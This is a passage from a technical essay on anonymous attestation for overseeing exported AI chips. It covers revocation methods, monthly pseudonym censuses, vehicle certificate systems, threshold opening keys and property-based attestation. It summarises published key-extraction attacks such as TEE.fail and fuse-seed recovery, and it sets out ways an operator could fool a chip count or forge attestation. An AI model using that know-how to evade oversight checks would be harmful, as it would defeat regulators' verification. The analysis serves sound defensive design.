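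Renewal also gives the issuer more information. A chip identifies itself to the issuer only once in ordinary DAA, but with daily renewal it would do so every day, over a network connection that may indicate its region. The issuer could then record which chips are running each day, even though the overseer sees only anonymous signatures. Refusals to renew would also be less transparent than a published revocation list, because outsiders could not tell how many chips the issuer had refused or why.

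Expiry offers little protection against a thief who has copied everything the chip uses to identify itself, because the thief can renew too. The issuer might notice two renewals for one chip on the same day, unless the thief had destroyed the original chip or arranged for it not to renew.

### Compromised and diverted chips

A chip is compromised if its key has leaked. Its signatures no longer prove that the chip made them, because anyone with the key can produce them. A diverted chip is one that has been moved in breach of its licence. Its key has not leaked and its signatures are genuine, but the authorities still want verifiers to reject it. They may know only its serial number, from a sales record or customs file.

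EPID's designers intended revocation for compromised chips. Brickell and Li write that a device that changes owners or is stolen does not need to be revoked, because it is still a valid device. The following table shows which revocation methods would work on a diverted AI chip.

| Method | What the revoker must know | Would a serial number be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the key | The chip's secret key | No |
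| Block a pseudonym | A signature by the chip under the same basename | No |
| List a signature | Any signature by the chip | No |
| List the joining pseudonym | Which pseudonym the chip gave when it joined | Yes, if the issuer filed it with the serial number |
| Revoke the group | Which group the chip belongs to | Yes, but every other member loses its credential too |
| Decline to renew | The chip's identity at renewal | Yes, once the current credential expires |

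The joining pseudonym is the most precise of these methods and requires fairly little computation. In the 2007 scheme, each one on the list requires about two exponentiations from the signer and the verifier, compared with six for a listed signature, because all joining pseudonyms share one base. The TPM schemes described earlier already give the issuer a similar value when a chip joins. An issuer for AI chips would have to keep these values with the serial numbers from the start, since it couldn't recover them later from anonymous signatures.

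Signature-based revocation might still work against a whole site. If the overseer has recorded which reports came from the network address of the site with 400 chips, and then learns that someone has moved all of them, it could list the 400 signatures from the last hour before the move without knowing any serial numbers. This would fail if the operator had arranged beforehand for chips at another site to answer through that address, because the overseer would then revoke compliant chips and miss the diverted ones.

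Revocation also doesn't stop a chip from computing. A smuggler who never needs to pass a check loses nothing when verifiers reject the chip. Revocation would matter if the chip needed a valid credential to keep running, or if the operator still wanted to include the chip in its licensed total.

### Stolen attestation keys

Researchers have extracted attestation keys from Intel and AMD processors several times. In *Foreshadow* (2018), Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues extracted one from SGX using only software. Their attack used speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions early on a guess and discards the results if the guess was wrong. The discarded work left traces that let them read an enclave's memory. They recovered a machine's EPID key and forged attestation responses with it.

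Another attack, SGAxe, showed how slowly the system could respond. The researchers ran a Twitter account that used a stolen EPID key to attest to anything people tweeted at it, and it signed over 100 statements within two hours. Verifiers continued to trust the key for a month after the researchers published. Intel could not quickly reject all vulnerable machines, because their owners first had to install updates. Some services never required the updates. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes extracting attestation keys from an outdated machine that the video player PowerDVD still accepted, because PowerDVD's makers could not expect every customer to update a PC's firmware. After a flaw in an AI chip, an overseer would similarly have to choose between accepting reports that might be forged and rejecting thousands of uncompromised chips.

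More recent attacks target servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built a device that sits between a server's memory and its processor and records the traffic. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but this version cost less than $1,000 in second-hand parts and needed only simple soldering. Intel's servers encrypt memory so that the same data at the same address always looks the same. By matching repeated patterns during a single signing operation, Chuang and colleagues recovered the key that an Intel processor in a fully updated machine uses to certify its attestation keys. They could then certify their own attestation keys and sign any report.

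They passed NVIDIA's check without extracting a key from an NVIDIA GPU, while running work with no hardware protection. They forged the processor's half of the attestation and presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own. An operator could use the same method to hide from an overseer what its own servers were doing.

Intel has told the researchers that it cannot fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update. Intel (2025) also maintains that its technology is not meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind. That position makes sense for a cloud customer who trusts the data centre to keep intruders out, but an overseer of AI chips is checking the operator who has physical access. In *Attestable Audit*, Imamura (2026) advises against giving physical access to a party with an incentive to cheat, and recommends a neutral host.

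*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that does not require touching the hardware. The attacker needs full control of the server's software and the ability to install old firmware. AMD derives each chip's attestation key from a secret seed in its fuses, using a chain of hashes designed so that old firmware cannot calculate the keys of newer versions. Shen and Qin used a flaw in how the chip decrypts its firmware to run their own code on the security processor. They then found that AMD had blocked software from reading the seed but not from writing to it.

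They could recover the seed one bit at a time because a fuse can change from 0 to 1 but never back. The attacker writes a 1 to the first bit and restarts the machine. The attestation key changes only if the bit was originally 0. After repeating this for all 256 bits, the attacker has the whole seed and can forge reports for any firmware version. The procedure sets every bit in the chip's own copy to 1, so the attacker has the only intact copy. The H100's attestation key also depends on a fused secret, and if anyone extracted that secret, firmware updates would not restore trust in the chip.

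Anonymity makes this kind of theft more harmful. The *Foreshadow* website explains that because nobody could link an SGX report to its signer, one compromised machine was enough to erode trust in all SGX machines. Suppose the operator that moved 400 of its 10,000 chips abroad used one stolen key to forge their reports. With ordinary certificates, all 400 reports would carry the same identity, so the overseer could spot them and block that chip. With unlinkable signatures, they would look like reports from 400 different chips. Even without a stolen key, the operator could fill the gap by having uncompromised chips report twice, but the key would also let it lie about the firmware.

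Basenames limit the damage a stolen key can do. Brickell and Li recommend them for registering accounts, and suggest that a service change its basename daily so that two machines could not use the same stolen key on the same day. The operator would then need 400 stolen keys to fake 400 chips. Stealing that many would be far more work than stealing one, though the operator could reuse the equipment.

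The defences that Chuang and colleagues propose would be hard to combine with anonymity. The stricter one accepts only particular processors that are known to be in secure places, so each processor must identify itself. The other verifies that the machine is in a trusted data centre. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes how to do this by matching the processor's report with one from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. The verifier then has to trust the provider, which in chip oversight may be the party under inspection.

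### Why Intel withdrew EPID

Intel began moving away from EPID in its server products. In 2018 it released the Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), a set of tools that use ordinary ECDSA digital signatures. Each machine gets its own certificate from Intel. Starting with the third generation of Xeon Scalable server processors, Intel supported only DCAP. On 2 April 2025 Intel closed the EPID attestation service, noting that many of the products that relied on it were no longer supported. ECDSA is now the only attestation method for SGX.

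The practical difference for customers was who checked the signatures. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation* explains that under EPID, a service that received a report had to check its validity with Intel's server. With DCAP, a data centre downloads the certificates and revocation lists for its machines in advance, refreshes them periodically, and checks the signatures itself. Revocation is also simpler, because Intel can list a machine's certificate as revoked without other machines having to prove that they haven't been revoked.

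Intel said it dropped EPID from the newer server processors "primarily" because data-centre customers had moved to a method that gave them more control and relied less on Intel's infrastructure. According to an Intel guide to DCAP, some customers ran networks that could not reach the internet, some did not want to leave decisions about trust to another company, and some ran distributed systems that should not depend on a single point of verification. The guide also mentions environments whose requirements conflict with EPID's privacy properties, but doesn't identify them.

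The first three complaints were about Intel's server, which anonymous attestation does not inherently require, and only the fourth was about anonymity. In Brickell and Li's published scheme, anyone with the group's public key and the current revocation lists can check a signature. A version of EPID that let customers check signatures themselves would have answered the first three complaints, so the withdrawal is weak evidence that customers disliked anonymity itself.

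It does suggest that few data-centre customers valued anonymity enough to insist on keeping it. They had little reason to, since EPID was meant to stop online services from recognising people's PCs. A data centre already knows which machines it owns, and the customers who check its reports have a contract with it. Neither the data centre nor its customers had to consider a foreign government collecting the reports. AMD's customers have a partial alternative, because a cloud provider's machines can sign with a key from the provider instead of the chip's own.

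Operators of AI chips would probably have the same preference for control. If every check had to go through the manufacturer's server, they could raise the same objections operators raised to EPID, however well the signatures hid their chips' identities.

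## Counting chips with pseudonyms that change each period

If chips sign anonymously, an operator can have one chip sign twice, so 9,600 chips could produce 10,000 valid signatures. An overseer can avoid double counting without identifying any chip by giving every chip the same basename, changing the basename each period, and counting pseudonyms instead of signatures. No overseer is known to have run such a census on AI chips, although TPMs and EPID use the same cryptography.

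### The protocol

Suppose that each exported chip joins one group when the operator installs it, and that the overseer counts the chips every month.

1. The overseer publishes a signed notice with a basename, such as "census, licence 4417, January 2027", a nonce and a deadline.
2. Each chip checks the notice and refuses it if the month is earlier than the last one it signed for. It then computes its pseudonym, signs the nonce, and proves that the issuer certified the key behind the pseudonym.
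3. The operator collects the signatures and forwards them.
4. The overseer discards signatures with the wrong basename, an old nonce or a revoked key, and counts the distinct pseudonyms that remain.

A chip's pseudonym depends only on the basename and the chip's secret key, so signing again with the same basename gives the same pseudonym. To be counted twice, a chip would need a second certified key, and an honest issuer certifies only one per chip. Two chips with different keys can't share a pseudonym, because different powers of the same base give different results. The number of distinct pseudonyms therefore equals the number of certified keys used to sign.

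The February basename hashes to an unrelated base, so matching a January pseudonym with a February one would require breaking the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption. *A Direct Anonymous Attestation Scheme for Embedded Devices*, by Ge and Tate, proves this for its scheme. Someone who seizes a chip could still make it sign again under an old basename, so chips in step 2 refuse earlier months. That rule works only if nobody can reset the chip's record of the latest month, and it doesn't help once someone has extracted the key.

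### Who chooses the basename

*How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) considers the similar problem of limiting how often each anonymous sensor, such as a device in a car that reports road conditions, can report in a period. The limit works only if all the sensors use the same label for a period and nobody uses that label again for another period.

An operator who could choose the period's label could give one chip two pseudonyms for the same period. "January 2027" and "Jan 2027" hash to different bases, so a chip that signed under both would be counted twice. The overseer can prevent this by accepting only one exact label for each period.

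A dishonest overseer could break either rule. It could link each chip's answers across January and February by using the same label in both months. If it sent each building a different label, it could sort the answers by building even after the operator had mixed them. The overseer must also avoid the label that the issuer used when the chips joined, because the issuer may have recorded those pseudonyms alongside the chips' serial numbers. Chips could enforce a fixed label format themselves instead of relying on their host computers. Smyth, Ryan and Chen (2008) found that DAA put an unnecessarily large burden on the host, and that corrupt administrators could exploit this to violate privacy.

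Two verifiers with competing interests, such as a foreign regulator and the host state, would also have to decide whether to use the same basename. If they did, each chip would have the same pseudonym in both sets of records, and they could pool what they knew about it. With different basenames, they could not reconcile their results. If one counted 9,700 chips and the other 9,650, neither could tell which chips the other had missed. A single public basename made from the licence number and the month is probably the best option for a count, since anyone can check it and nobody has discretion over it.

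### How long a period should last

Ge and Tate designed their scheme for phones and other small devices. The verifier sets the interval within which it can link a device's signatures. A shorter interval gives the device more privacy but makes misuse harder to detect. If one pseudonym appears too often, somebody has probably compromised the device, but a verifier that changes the pseudonym every minute is unlikely to notice.

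A month is long enough for a census that needs one answer per chip. If the chips also report their firmware every hour, those reports should not use the monthly basename. Otherwise the overseer could follow each chip for a month and see when it was switched off.

### 10,000 shipped, 9,700 counted

Suppose the January census returns 9,700 distinct pseudonyms. If no keys have leaked and the issuer is honest, 9,700 chips answered. The manufacturer's shipment records show that it exported 10,000, so 300 did not answer.

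The overseer cannot tell which 300 chips didn't answer, because it cannot match pseudonyms with serial numbers. It also cannot tell where those chips are or why they didn't answer. Someone may have smuggled them abroad, they may be broken or switched off, or the operator may have withheld their signatures. The 9,700 chips that answered may not be where they should be either, since a chip in another country can answer over the network.

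The overseer needs only a current total from the shipment records, not a list of serial numbers. The issuer and the manufacturer can help explain any gap between that total and the number of pseudonyms counted. If the gap is 300 chips, of which 50 never joined the group and 60 are back with the manufacturer for repair, 190 remain unexplained. The issuer can also work out which 50 never joined, because chips identify themselves when they join.

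Suppose February's count is also 9,700. The missing chips may be the same 300 as in January, which would suggest diversion, or a different 300, which would suggest routine repairs. Between 300 and 600 chips have missed at least one count. The overseer could investigate by adding a quarterly census with its own basename, in which chips may answer at any time during the three months. A quarterly count of 9,990 would mean that most absences were temporary. However, a chip that answered in January and left the country in March would still be counted.

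The operator could also name the 300 missing chips, and the overseer could check the list using EPID's revocation methods. The issuer would put the joining pseudonyms of those chips on a temporary revocation list, and the overseer would repeat the census, with each chip that answered having to prove it was not one of the 300. If the count was still 9,700, every other chip must have answered, so the operator had named the right ones. This would take 2.9 million proofs, compared with 120 million a day in the earlier revocation example. Only the 300 named chips would lose their anonymity, and an inspector could then ask to see any that the operator said were broken.

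### Linking signatures afterwards

The overseer has to choose a basename before the chips sign, but some group signature schemes allow signatures to be linked later. In schemes with controlled linkability, an authority with a secret key can tell whether two signatures came from the same signer, but not who the signer was. Blazy, Derler and colleagues, in *Non-Interactive Plaintext (In-)Equality Proofs and Group Signatures with Verifiable Controllable Linkability*, object that users normally have to trust this authority completely, and propose that it prove that its answers are correct. Counting signers this way is also inefficient. Garms and Lehmann, in *Group Signatures with Selective Linkability*, point out that comparing every pair among *n* signatures takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 requests, which is about 47 million for 9,700 signatures.

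Garms and Lehmann instead use a converter that processes signatures in batches. Each signature contains a value derived from the signer's key, encrypted differently every time. The overseer adds a second layer of encryption and sends the batch to the converter, which removes the first layer, raises every value to the same random power, shuffles the results and returns them. When the overseer removes its own layer, signatures from the same chip show the same value. The converter learns nothing about the contents, and because it uses a new random power for each batch, the overseer cannot link signatures from different batches.

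This could settle the question about February. The overseer would submit both months' signatures in one batch and count the distinct values. A count of 9,700 would mean that the same 300 chips were missing both times, and 10,000 would mean that no chip was missing both times. All the signed messages within a month would have to be identical, because the overseer could use unique messages to match the shuffled results with the originals. The operator would also have to trust whoever ran the converter, since an overseer that controlled it could link all of a chip's signatures to each other, though not to a serial number.

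In *Group Signatures with User-Controlled and Sequential Linkability*, Diaz and Lehmann let the signer decide which signatures to link. Each signature has a pseudonym for its period, and the signer can later prove that a set of signatures came from the same key. An operator could use this to show an inspector that a particular chip had answered every census since its installation.

An extended version also proves that the signer has not left out any signature between the first and the last. Each signature includes the hash of a new secret number and a second hash that combines this number with the previous one. The signer later reveals the numbers, and the verifier checks that they form an unbroken chain. The scheme needs a public board from which nobody can delete signatures. Its guarantee covers signers who were honest at first and became corrupt later, so it would suit a chip whose key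 was stolen during use but not one that ran malicious firmware from the start.

### Allowing several answers per period

The scheme by Camenisch and colleagues lets each device give *n* unlinkable answers per period. Every answer includes a serial number, computed from a secret seed, the period and a counter, and a proof that the counter is between 0 and *n* − 1. A chip therefore has only *n* valid serial numbers per period. If each chip could answer 24 times a day, 240,000 distinct serial numbers would have to come from at least 10,000 chips. But if the overseer received 239,000, it couldn't tell whether about 42 chips had been absent all day or 1,000 chips had each missed one answer.

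A device that uses the same counter twice reveals its identity. Each answer includes a tag *E* = *pk* · *m*^*R*, where *pk* is the device's public key, *m* is a secret value that depends on the counter, and *R* is a random number from the verifier. In the small example with remainders after division by 23, let *pk* = 13 and *m* = 8. If *R* = 2, the tag is 4, which doesn't reveal *pk* to anyone who doesn't know *m*. If the device uses the same counter again and the verifier picks *R* = 5, the tag is 1. Dividing the second tag by the first gives 6, which equals *m*^3, so *m* is 8. Dividing the first tag by 8^2 then gives 13, the public key.

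With *n* = 1, this would identify a chip if someone used its stolen key to answer a census that the chip also answered. Ordinary pseudonyms would only show that there had been a duplicate. A chip that restarted, lost its record of having answered, and answered again would also reveal its identity, so Camenisch and colleagues offer a version that tolerates a set number of repeats. An overseer that reused a period's label would make honest chips look like clones and learn their identities.

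Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez (2026), in *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography*, describe a similar system for websites. If a client exceeds its limit, its requests can be linked to each other, but the client is not identified. Only someone with the issuer's private key can verify an answer. This would be awkward for chip oversight, because a host state that wanted to check the overseer's count would need that key, and could then create credentials for chips that did not exist. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) notes that publicly verifiable versions are possible with additional overhead. But the IETF working group abandoned the system in July 2026 because it had not found an attractive version whose unlinkability would withstand quantum computers, according to the record for *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* by Faz Hernandez, Yun and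 Wood (2026).

Cloudflare estimates that simpler single-use tokens need about half a kilobyte of communication each. They would work poorly for a census, because an operator could collect tokens from its chips, ship the chips abroad and redeem the tokens later. A signature on a fresh nonce at least shows that someone had the key at the time of the census.

These are the published costs of the main schemes. Only Diaz and Lehmann's are measured times, from a laptop.

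| Scheme | Signing | Verifying | Linking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and Tate | 5,561 modular multiplications (3,310 without a pseudonym) | Not given | Compare pseudonyms |
| Garms and Lehmann | 31 exponentiations | 23 exponentiations, 2 pairings | 7 exponentiations per signature for the converter, 8 for the verifier |
| Diaz and Lehmann | Under 5 ms | Under 5 ms | About 40 ms to link 100 signatures, 20 ms to check the proof |
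| Camenisch and colleagues, *n* = 1 | 13 exponentiations | 8 exponentiations | Compare serial numbers |

Brickell and Li put EPID signing at under 20 milliseconds, so even much slower security hardware could manage one signature a month.

### Stolen keys and borrowed chips

A stolen key adds to the count only if the original chip doesn't answer, so an operator hiding 300 missing chips would need the keys of 300 chips that don't answer. Leaving the diverted chips connected to the network would usually be easier. A leak of the issuer's key would be far more serious, because the thief could certify any number of imaginary chips. The overseer would notice if the count exceeded the number of chips that had joined, but not if the thief added only enough imaginary chips to replace the missing ones. After such a leak, every chip would have to join a new group and identify itself to the issuer again.

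Totals for individual sites are easier to manipulate. Suppose the overseer uses a different basename for each of the four sites, and the 400 chips at the smallest site have disappeared. The overseer counts the largest site on Monday and the smallest on Tuesday. On Tuesday the operator has 400 chips from the largest site answer again under the smallest site's basename. They receive new pseudonyms, so the overseer gets the expected totals of 8,000, 1,000, 600 and 400. If all four sites shared one basename, the overseer would see 400 repeated pseudonyms and count 9,600 chips. But a shared basename reduces privacy, because the overseer can see when a chip answers at two sites, including after a legitimate transfer.

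An operator that wanted to hide transfers might insist on a separate basename for each site. The overseer could then challenge all the sites at once, with a deadline too short to move chips between them. This would reveal how many chips at each site were switched on at that moment, and would count some busy chips as missing. It also wouldn't stop the operator from forwarding the smallest site's challenge to the largest site over the network. To prevent that, the firmware could refuse to sign for more than one site per month, but the count would then be reliable only if the chip's memory couldn't be reset.

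None of these measures confirms which site a chip is at. Even with a shared basename, 400 chips at the largest site could answer only for the smallest site, which would make the missing chips appear to be from the largest. Keeping each site's basename for three months would make it harder to borrow different chips each time, because the overseer could check whether the same 400 answered every month. But the overseer could also track each of those chips for the whole three months.

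## Identifying a device only by joint decision: vehicle certificates and group signatures

With direct anonymous attestation, nobody can work out which chip made a signature, even if the signature is evidence of a breach. Other systems keep devices anonymous by default but let several organisations identify or exclude a device if they agree. Carmakers have designed such a system for road vehicles.

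### How the vehicle system divides knowledge

Connected vehicles broadcast their position and speed up to ten times a second so that nearby cars can warn their drivers of a likely crash. Each car signs its messages so that others can reject fakes. If a car always used the same certificate, anyone with radio receivers along the road could follow it. To prevent this, the Security Credential Management System (SCMS), which carmakers developed with the US Department of Transportation, gives each car many short-lived certificates. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) recommends at least 20 a week, which the car might rotate every five minutes. For 300 million vehicles, that comes to about 300 billion certificates a year.

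Rotation hides a car from people at the roadside, but an organisation that issued all the certificates could still keep a list of who had which. The system divides the work to prevent this:

- The **registration authority** knows which car is asking for certificates. It passes them on in encrypted form and cannot read them.
- The **pseudonym certificate authority** makes the certificates. It doesn't know which car will get them, because the registration authority first shuffles requests from many cars together.
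- Two **linkage authorities** supply secret numbers that make it possible to revoke a car later.
- A **proxy** removes network addresses, so the registration authority doesn't learn where a car is.

A car may hold three years' worth of certificates, or about 3,000, and listing them all would make revocation lists far too long. To keep the lists short, each of the two linkage authorities picks a random seed for each car and hashes it every week to get the next week's seed. From the weekly seed, it calculates one number per certificate. The pseudonym certificate authority combines the two authorities' numbers by writing a 1 wherever their binary digits differ and a 0 elsewhere. If one number is 1011 and the other is 0110, the certificate contains 1101. Someone who knows only one of the two numbers learns nothing about the result.

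To revoke a car, the two linkage authorities release its seeds for the current week. Other cars hash these forward to calculate the number in each of the revoked car's remaining certificates, and reject its messages. Nobody can run a hash backwards, so the car's messages from earlier weeks remain unlinkable, unlike the old signatures of a chip whose EPID key is published. A list of 10,000 revoked cars is about 400 kilobytes.

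A separate misbehaviour authority decides which cars to revoke. If it receives complaints about two certificates, it can ask the pseudonym certificate authority for the encrypted numbers behind them, and then ask one linkage authority whether both belong to the same car. The linkage authority can answer with just yes or no. To revoke a car, the misbehaviour authority needs help from the pseudonym certificate authority, the registration authority and both linkage authorities. The registration authority also stops issuing certificates to the car, but doesn't tell the misbehaviour authority which car it is.

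These protections depend on the organisations keeping their records separate. The registration authority and the pseudonym certificate authority could together match every certificate to a car. The two linkage authorities could together work out which certificates belonged to the same car, and so could either one working with the pseudonym certificate authority. Brecht and colleagues therefore require separate organisations to run these authorities. They also recommend that the authorities accept only signed requests from investigators, limit the number of requests, and keep logs for regular audits.

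### Deployment on roads

A production-ready version opened for federal pilot sites in September 2017, according to USDOT's *Security Credential Management System (SCMS)*. Earlier that year, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, had proposed requiring the radios in all new light vehicles. It withdrew the proposal in November 2023, after a new communications protocol appeared and the rules for the radio band changed.

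Several companies now issue certificates for real deployments, according to USDOT's *V2X Security factsheet*. However, the United States and Canada have no commonly accepted policy for running a certificate system. 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025), a report from an industry association, warns that devices with certificates from different providers may therefore not trust each other's messages. In 2026 three federally funded sites were still demonstrating that their technology was ready, according to USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone*.

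Revoking certificates is less proven than issuing them. Henry (2019), in *Misbehavior Detection in V2X Communications*, criticised the system's lack of misbehaviour management and expected difficulties at scale. *Towards a Zero Trust Decentralized Identity Management System for Secure Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) still describes delivering revocation lists on time as difficult in dense traffic.

Delivering the list would be much easier for AI chips, because only the overseer would need it. The vehicle system also uses ordinary signatures, which might suit existing chips better than DAA does. But a car with 20 valid certificates can pose as 20 cars, so a monthly census would require each chip to have exactly one certificate per month. For the 10,000 exported chips in the earlier example, that is 120,000 certificates a year.

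### Group signatures with an opener

A group signature can include the signer's identity in a form that only one party, the opener, can read. Chaum and van Heyst introduced group signatures, and *Short Group Signatures* (Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, 2004) reduced them to about the size of an ordinary RSA signature. Signers join the group and verifiers check signatures much as in DAA.

A common method is for the signer to encrypt its identity with the opener's public key. The small example from the earlier sections, which uses remainders after division by 23, shows how this works. The opener's secret key is 4, so its public key is 2^4 = 16. The chip's identity is its own public key, 13. The chip picks a random number, say 3, and puts two numbers in its signature: 2^3 = 8, and 13·16^3, which leaves 3. The opener raises the first number to its secret key and gets 8^4, which leaves 2, the same remainder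 as 16^3. It then divides the second number by 2 to get 13, because 13·2 = 26 leaves 3.

The chip uses a new random number for each signature, so to everyone else its signatures look unrelated to one another. Each signature must also include a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted identity is the one the issuer certified. Without this proof, a chip could encrypt nonsense or another chip's identity.

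The opener could also lie, so the definition in *Nicknames for Group Signatures* (2025) requires it to supply a proof along with the name. In this example, the opener would use the double check that TPMs use for pseudonyms to prove that the same power turns 2 into 16 and 8 into 2. Anyone can then confirm the identification without learning the opener's key.

### Splitting the opening key

Secret sharing divides a key among *n* holders so that any *t* of them can use it and fewer than *t* learn nothing about it. Shamir's method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and so on. For a 3-of-5 split, the secret is the height of a parabola at *x* = 0, and each of the five holders gets its height at a different nonzero *x*.

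In the small example, exponents are remainders after division by 11. The parabola *x*² + *x* + 4 equals the opener's key, 4, at *x* = 0. The holders at *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 receive the shares 6, 10, 5, 2 and 1. Any three shares determine the parabola, but any two are consistent with every possible key.

The holders can open a signature without reconstructing the key. Suppose the first three agree to open the signature above. Each raises 8 to the power of its share and publishes the result, giving 13, 3 and 16. The formula for a parabola through their three points would give the key as 3·6 − 3·10 + 5 = −7, which leaves 4. Anyone can instead use the same multipliers as powers of the published results and calculate 13^3 · 16 / 3^3, which leaves 2, the number needed to recover the chip's identity. Each holder also proves that it used its real share.

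If one party drew the parabola, that party would know the key. To avoid this, each holder can draw its own random parabola and send every other holder one point on it. Each holder then adds up the points it has, and the sums lie on a combined parabola that nobody has seen in full.

*Short Threshold Dynamic Group Signatures* divides both the issuer's key and the opener's key in this way. A signature consists of two elliptic-curve points and three ordinary numbers. On BLS12-381, a widely used curve, that would be 192 bytes, or under 2 megabytes for one signature from each of the 10,000 chips. Signing should take milliseconds on an ordinary processor, judging by Diaz and Lehmann's measurements of their own group signatures. Dividing the issuer's key would also make it harder to certify imaginary chips, since no issuer could do it alone. But the other issuers would still depend on the manufacturer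 to tell them which chips are real.

Some group signature schemes can limit which members are traceable. In *Accountable Tracing Signatures from Lattices* (2019), the group manager decides when a member joins whether that member's signatures can be opened. For untraceable members, the manager uses an encryption key whose secret half it doesn't have. States could agree to use such a scheme so that only chips sold to certain buyers would be traceable.

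### Three of five

Suppose five bodies hold shares of the opening key for the 10,000 chips: the manufacturer, the exporting state, the host state, a neutral international body, and a trustee chosen by the data-centre industry. This is how the choice of *t* changes their power:

| Shares needed (*t*) | Smallest coalitions that can open | Of these, without the host state | Refusals needed to block |
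|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With *t* = 3, the exporting state needs two partners, and any two of the manufacturer, the neutral body and the trustee would do. The host state can block an opening only if two others also refuse. A lost share has the same effect as a refusal, so an opening is still possible after two shares are lost, but not after three.

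The table assumes that the holders are independent, but they may not be. The manufacturer probably has to obey the exporting state's laws. If the trustee is based there too, the exporting state might be able to compel both of them and open signatures whenever it likes. If *t* were raised to 4, the exporting state would also need the agreement of the neutral body or the host state. But the host state and one ally could then block any opening, and losing two shares would make opening impossible.

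The holders could instead require the neutral body plus any two others. They would split the key into two numbers that add up to it, give one to the neutral body, and share the other among the remaining four with a threshold of two. The exporting state and the manufacturer could then open a signature only if the neutral body agreed, and the host state alone could not stop them. This arrangement would depend on the neutral body being neutral and not losing its number.

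Opening a signature would be most useful when the signature itself is suspicious, for example because it reports banned firmware or comes from a network address in another country. The holders would recover the chip's identity, the issuer would match it to a serial number, and the sales records would show who bought the chip.

It would be much less useful for finding chips that have stopped reporting. The 300 missing chips in the census example left no signatures to open, so the holders could identify them only by opening the other 9,700 chips' signatures and comparing the results with the shipment list. That would identify every chip that had complied.

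### Objections to an opening key

**An opening key is a target for thieves.** Whoever obtains it can identify the chip behind every archived signature, including those made years earlier. Under a 3-of-5 split, a thief has to break into three organisations, but could take years to do it. The holders can give the thief less time by refreshing their shares. They add a random parabola whose height at zero is 0, which changes every share but leaves the key the same. Shares stolen before a refresh don't work with shares stolen after it. The holders could also switch to a new opening key every year and delete the old shares. If three of the five actually deleted theirs, the remaining shares couldn't open the old signatures.

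**The holders may use the key for more than they agreed.** If they set it up to investigate smuggling, the cryptography wouldn't prevent them from later using it to count the chips a particular company runs. A limit on the number of openings, like the one Brecht and colleagues recommend for vehicle investigations, would at least slow mass identification, but any three holders could agree to ignore the limit.

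**Secret openings are hard to detect.** The holders need only the signature and their shares, and the chip takes no part, so its operator can't notice. Brickell and Li left an opener out of EPID for this reason. One remedy is to require an entry in a public log before each opening, which could give the date and the legal grounds without naming the chip. An honest holder would refuse to help until the entry appeared, so a secret opening would need three dishonest holders. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (2023) similarly argues that a group of notaries should have to approve any tracing of signers. Proofs of correct opening stop the holders from blaming the wrong chip, but they don't prevent secret openings, because three holders who open a signature privately don't have to publish a proof.

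**A host state may be able to veto an investigation.** It can do so alone only when *t* = 5, but it may refuse a lower threshold. It could also order operators to stop their chips from signing, which no threshold would prevent.

### How far the Clipper comparison holds

The usual cautionary example of keeping keys for government access is the Clipper chip, which the US government announced in 1993 for encrypting phone calls. Each chip had its own secret key, and two federal agencies each held half of a copy of that key. With a warrant, investigators could obtain both halves and decrypt the calls.

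Clipper had a technical flaw. Each call began with a block of data containing the call's key, encrypted so that investigators could recover it. The receiving chip used a 16-bit checksum to decide whether the block was genuine. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average. The call would still be encrypted, but investigators could not recover its key. Clipper also failed commercially. The government kept the encryption method secret, so outside experts could not check it properly, and few people wanted a phone their government could listen to when ordinary encryption was available.

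Critics have compared chip location checks to Clipper too, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). Advocates reply that the checks would not reveal what a customer does with a chip. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, accepts that Clipper had severe privacy and security flaws but argues that well-designed chip mechanisms need neither secret monitoring nor back doors.

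That reply works less well for an opening key, because the key is a deliberate way around the chip's anonymity and its holders could use it in secret. Still, the comparison with Clipper is weaker than it first appears. Opening a signature reveals which chip made it, whereas Clipper's keys revealed what people said. The methods are public, and the zero-knowledge proof prevents the trick that Blaze found, because verifiers reject a signature whose encrypted identity is not the certified one. Clipper also gave the government access that ordinary encryption would have denied it, while a group signature would reveal less than AI chips do now, since they already disclose their identity whenever they attest.

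Clipper is most relevant to the choice of key holders. Both agencies that held parts of its key belonged to the US government, so splitting the key offered foreign buyers no protection from that government. A 3-of-5 split would have the same defect if the exporting state could give orders to the manufacturer and the trustee.

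## Property-based attestation, from the 2004 proposal to AI workloads

Anonymous signatures hide a chip's identity but not its configuration. With property-based attestation, the chip proves only that its configuration has a property the overseer cares about, for example that a required limit on its performance is active.

In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, Sadeghi and Stüble (2004) objected that a hash identifies software without showing whether the software is acceptable. A film company that wanted to send films only to PCs with sound copy protection would have to assess every operating system at every patch level. It would probably accept a few popular systems and refuse the rest, and large companies could use this to shut out Linux. An attacker could also learn from the hashes exactly what a machine was running.

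In *Property Attestation* (2004), Poritz, Schunter and colleagues made similar complaints but conceded that hashes work well in a company network where all the machines have one of a few configurations. A fleet of AI chips from one manufacturer resembles that network more than it does the world's home PCs. An overseer could easily keep a list of 12 approved firmware versions, and no rival firmware suppliers need protection from discrimination. The remaining complaints still apply, since a hash doesn't show that a limit works and it helps attackers.

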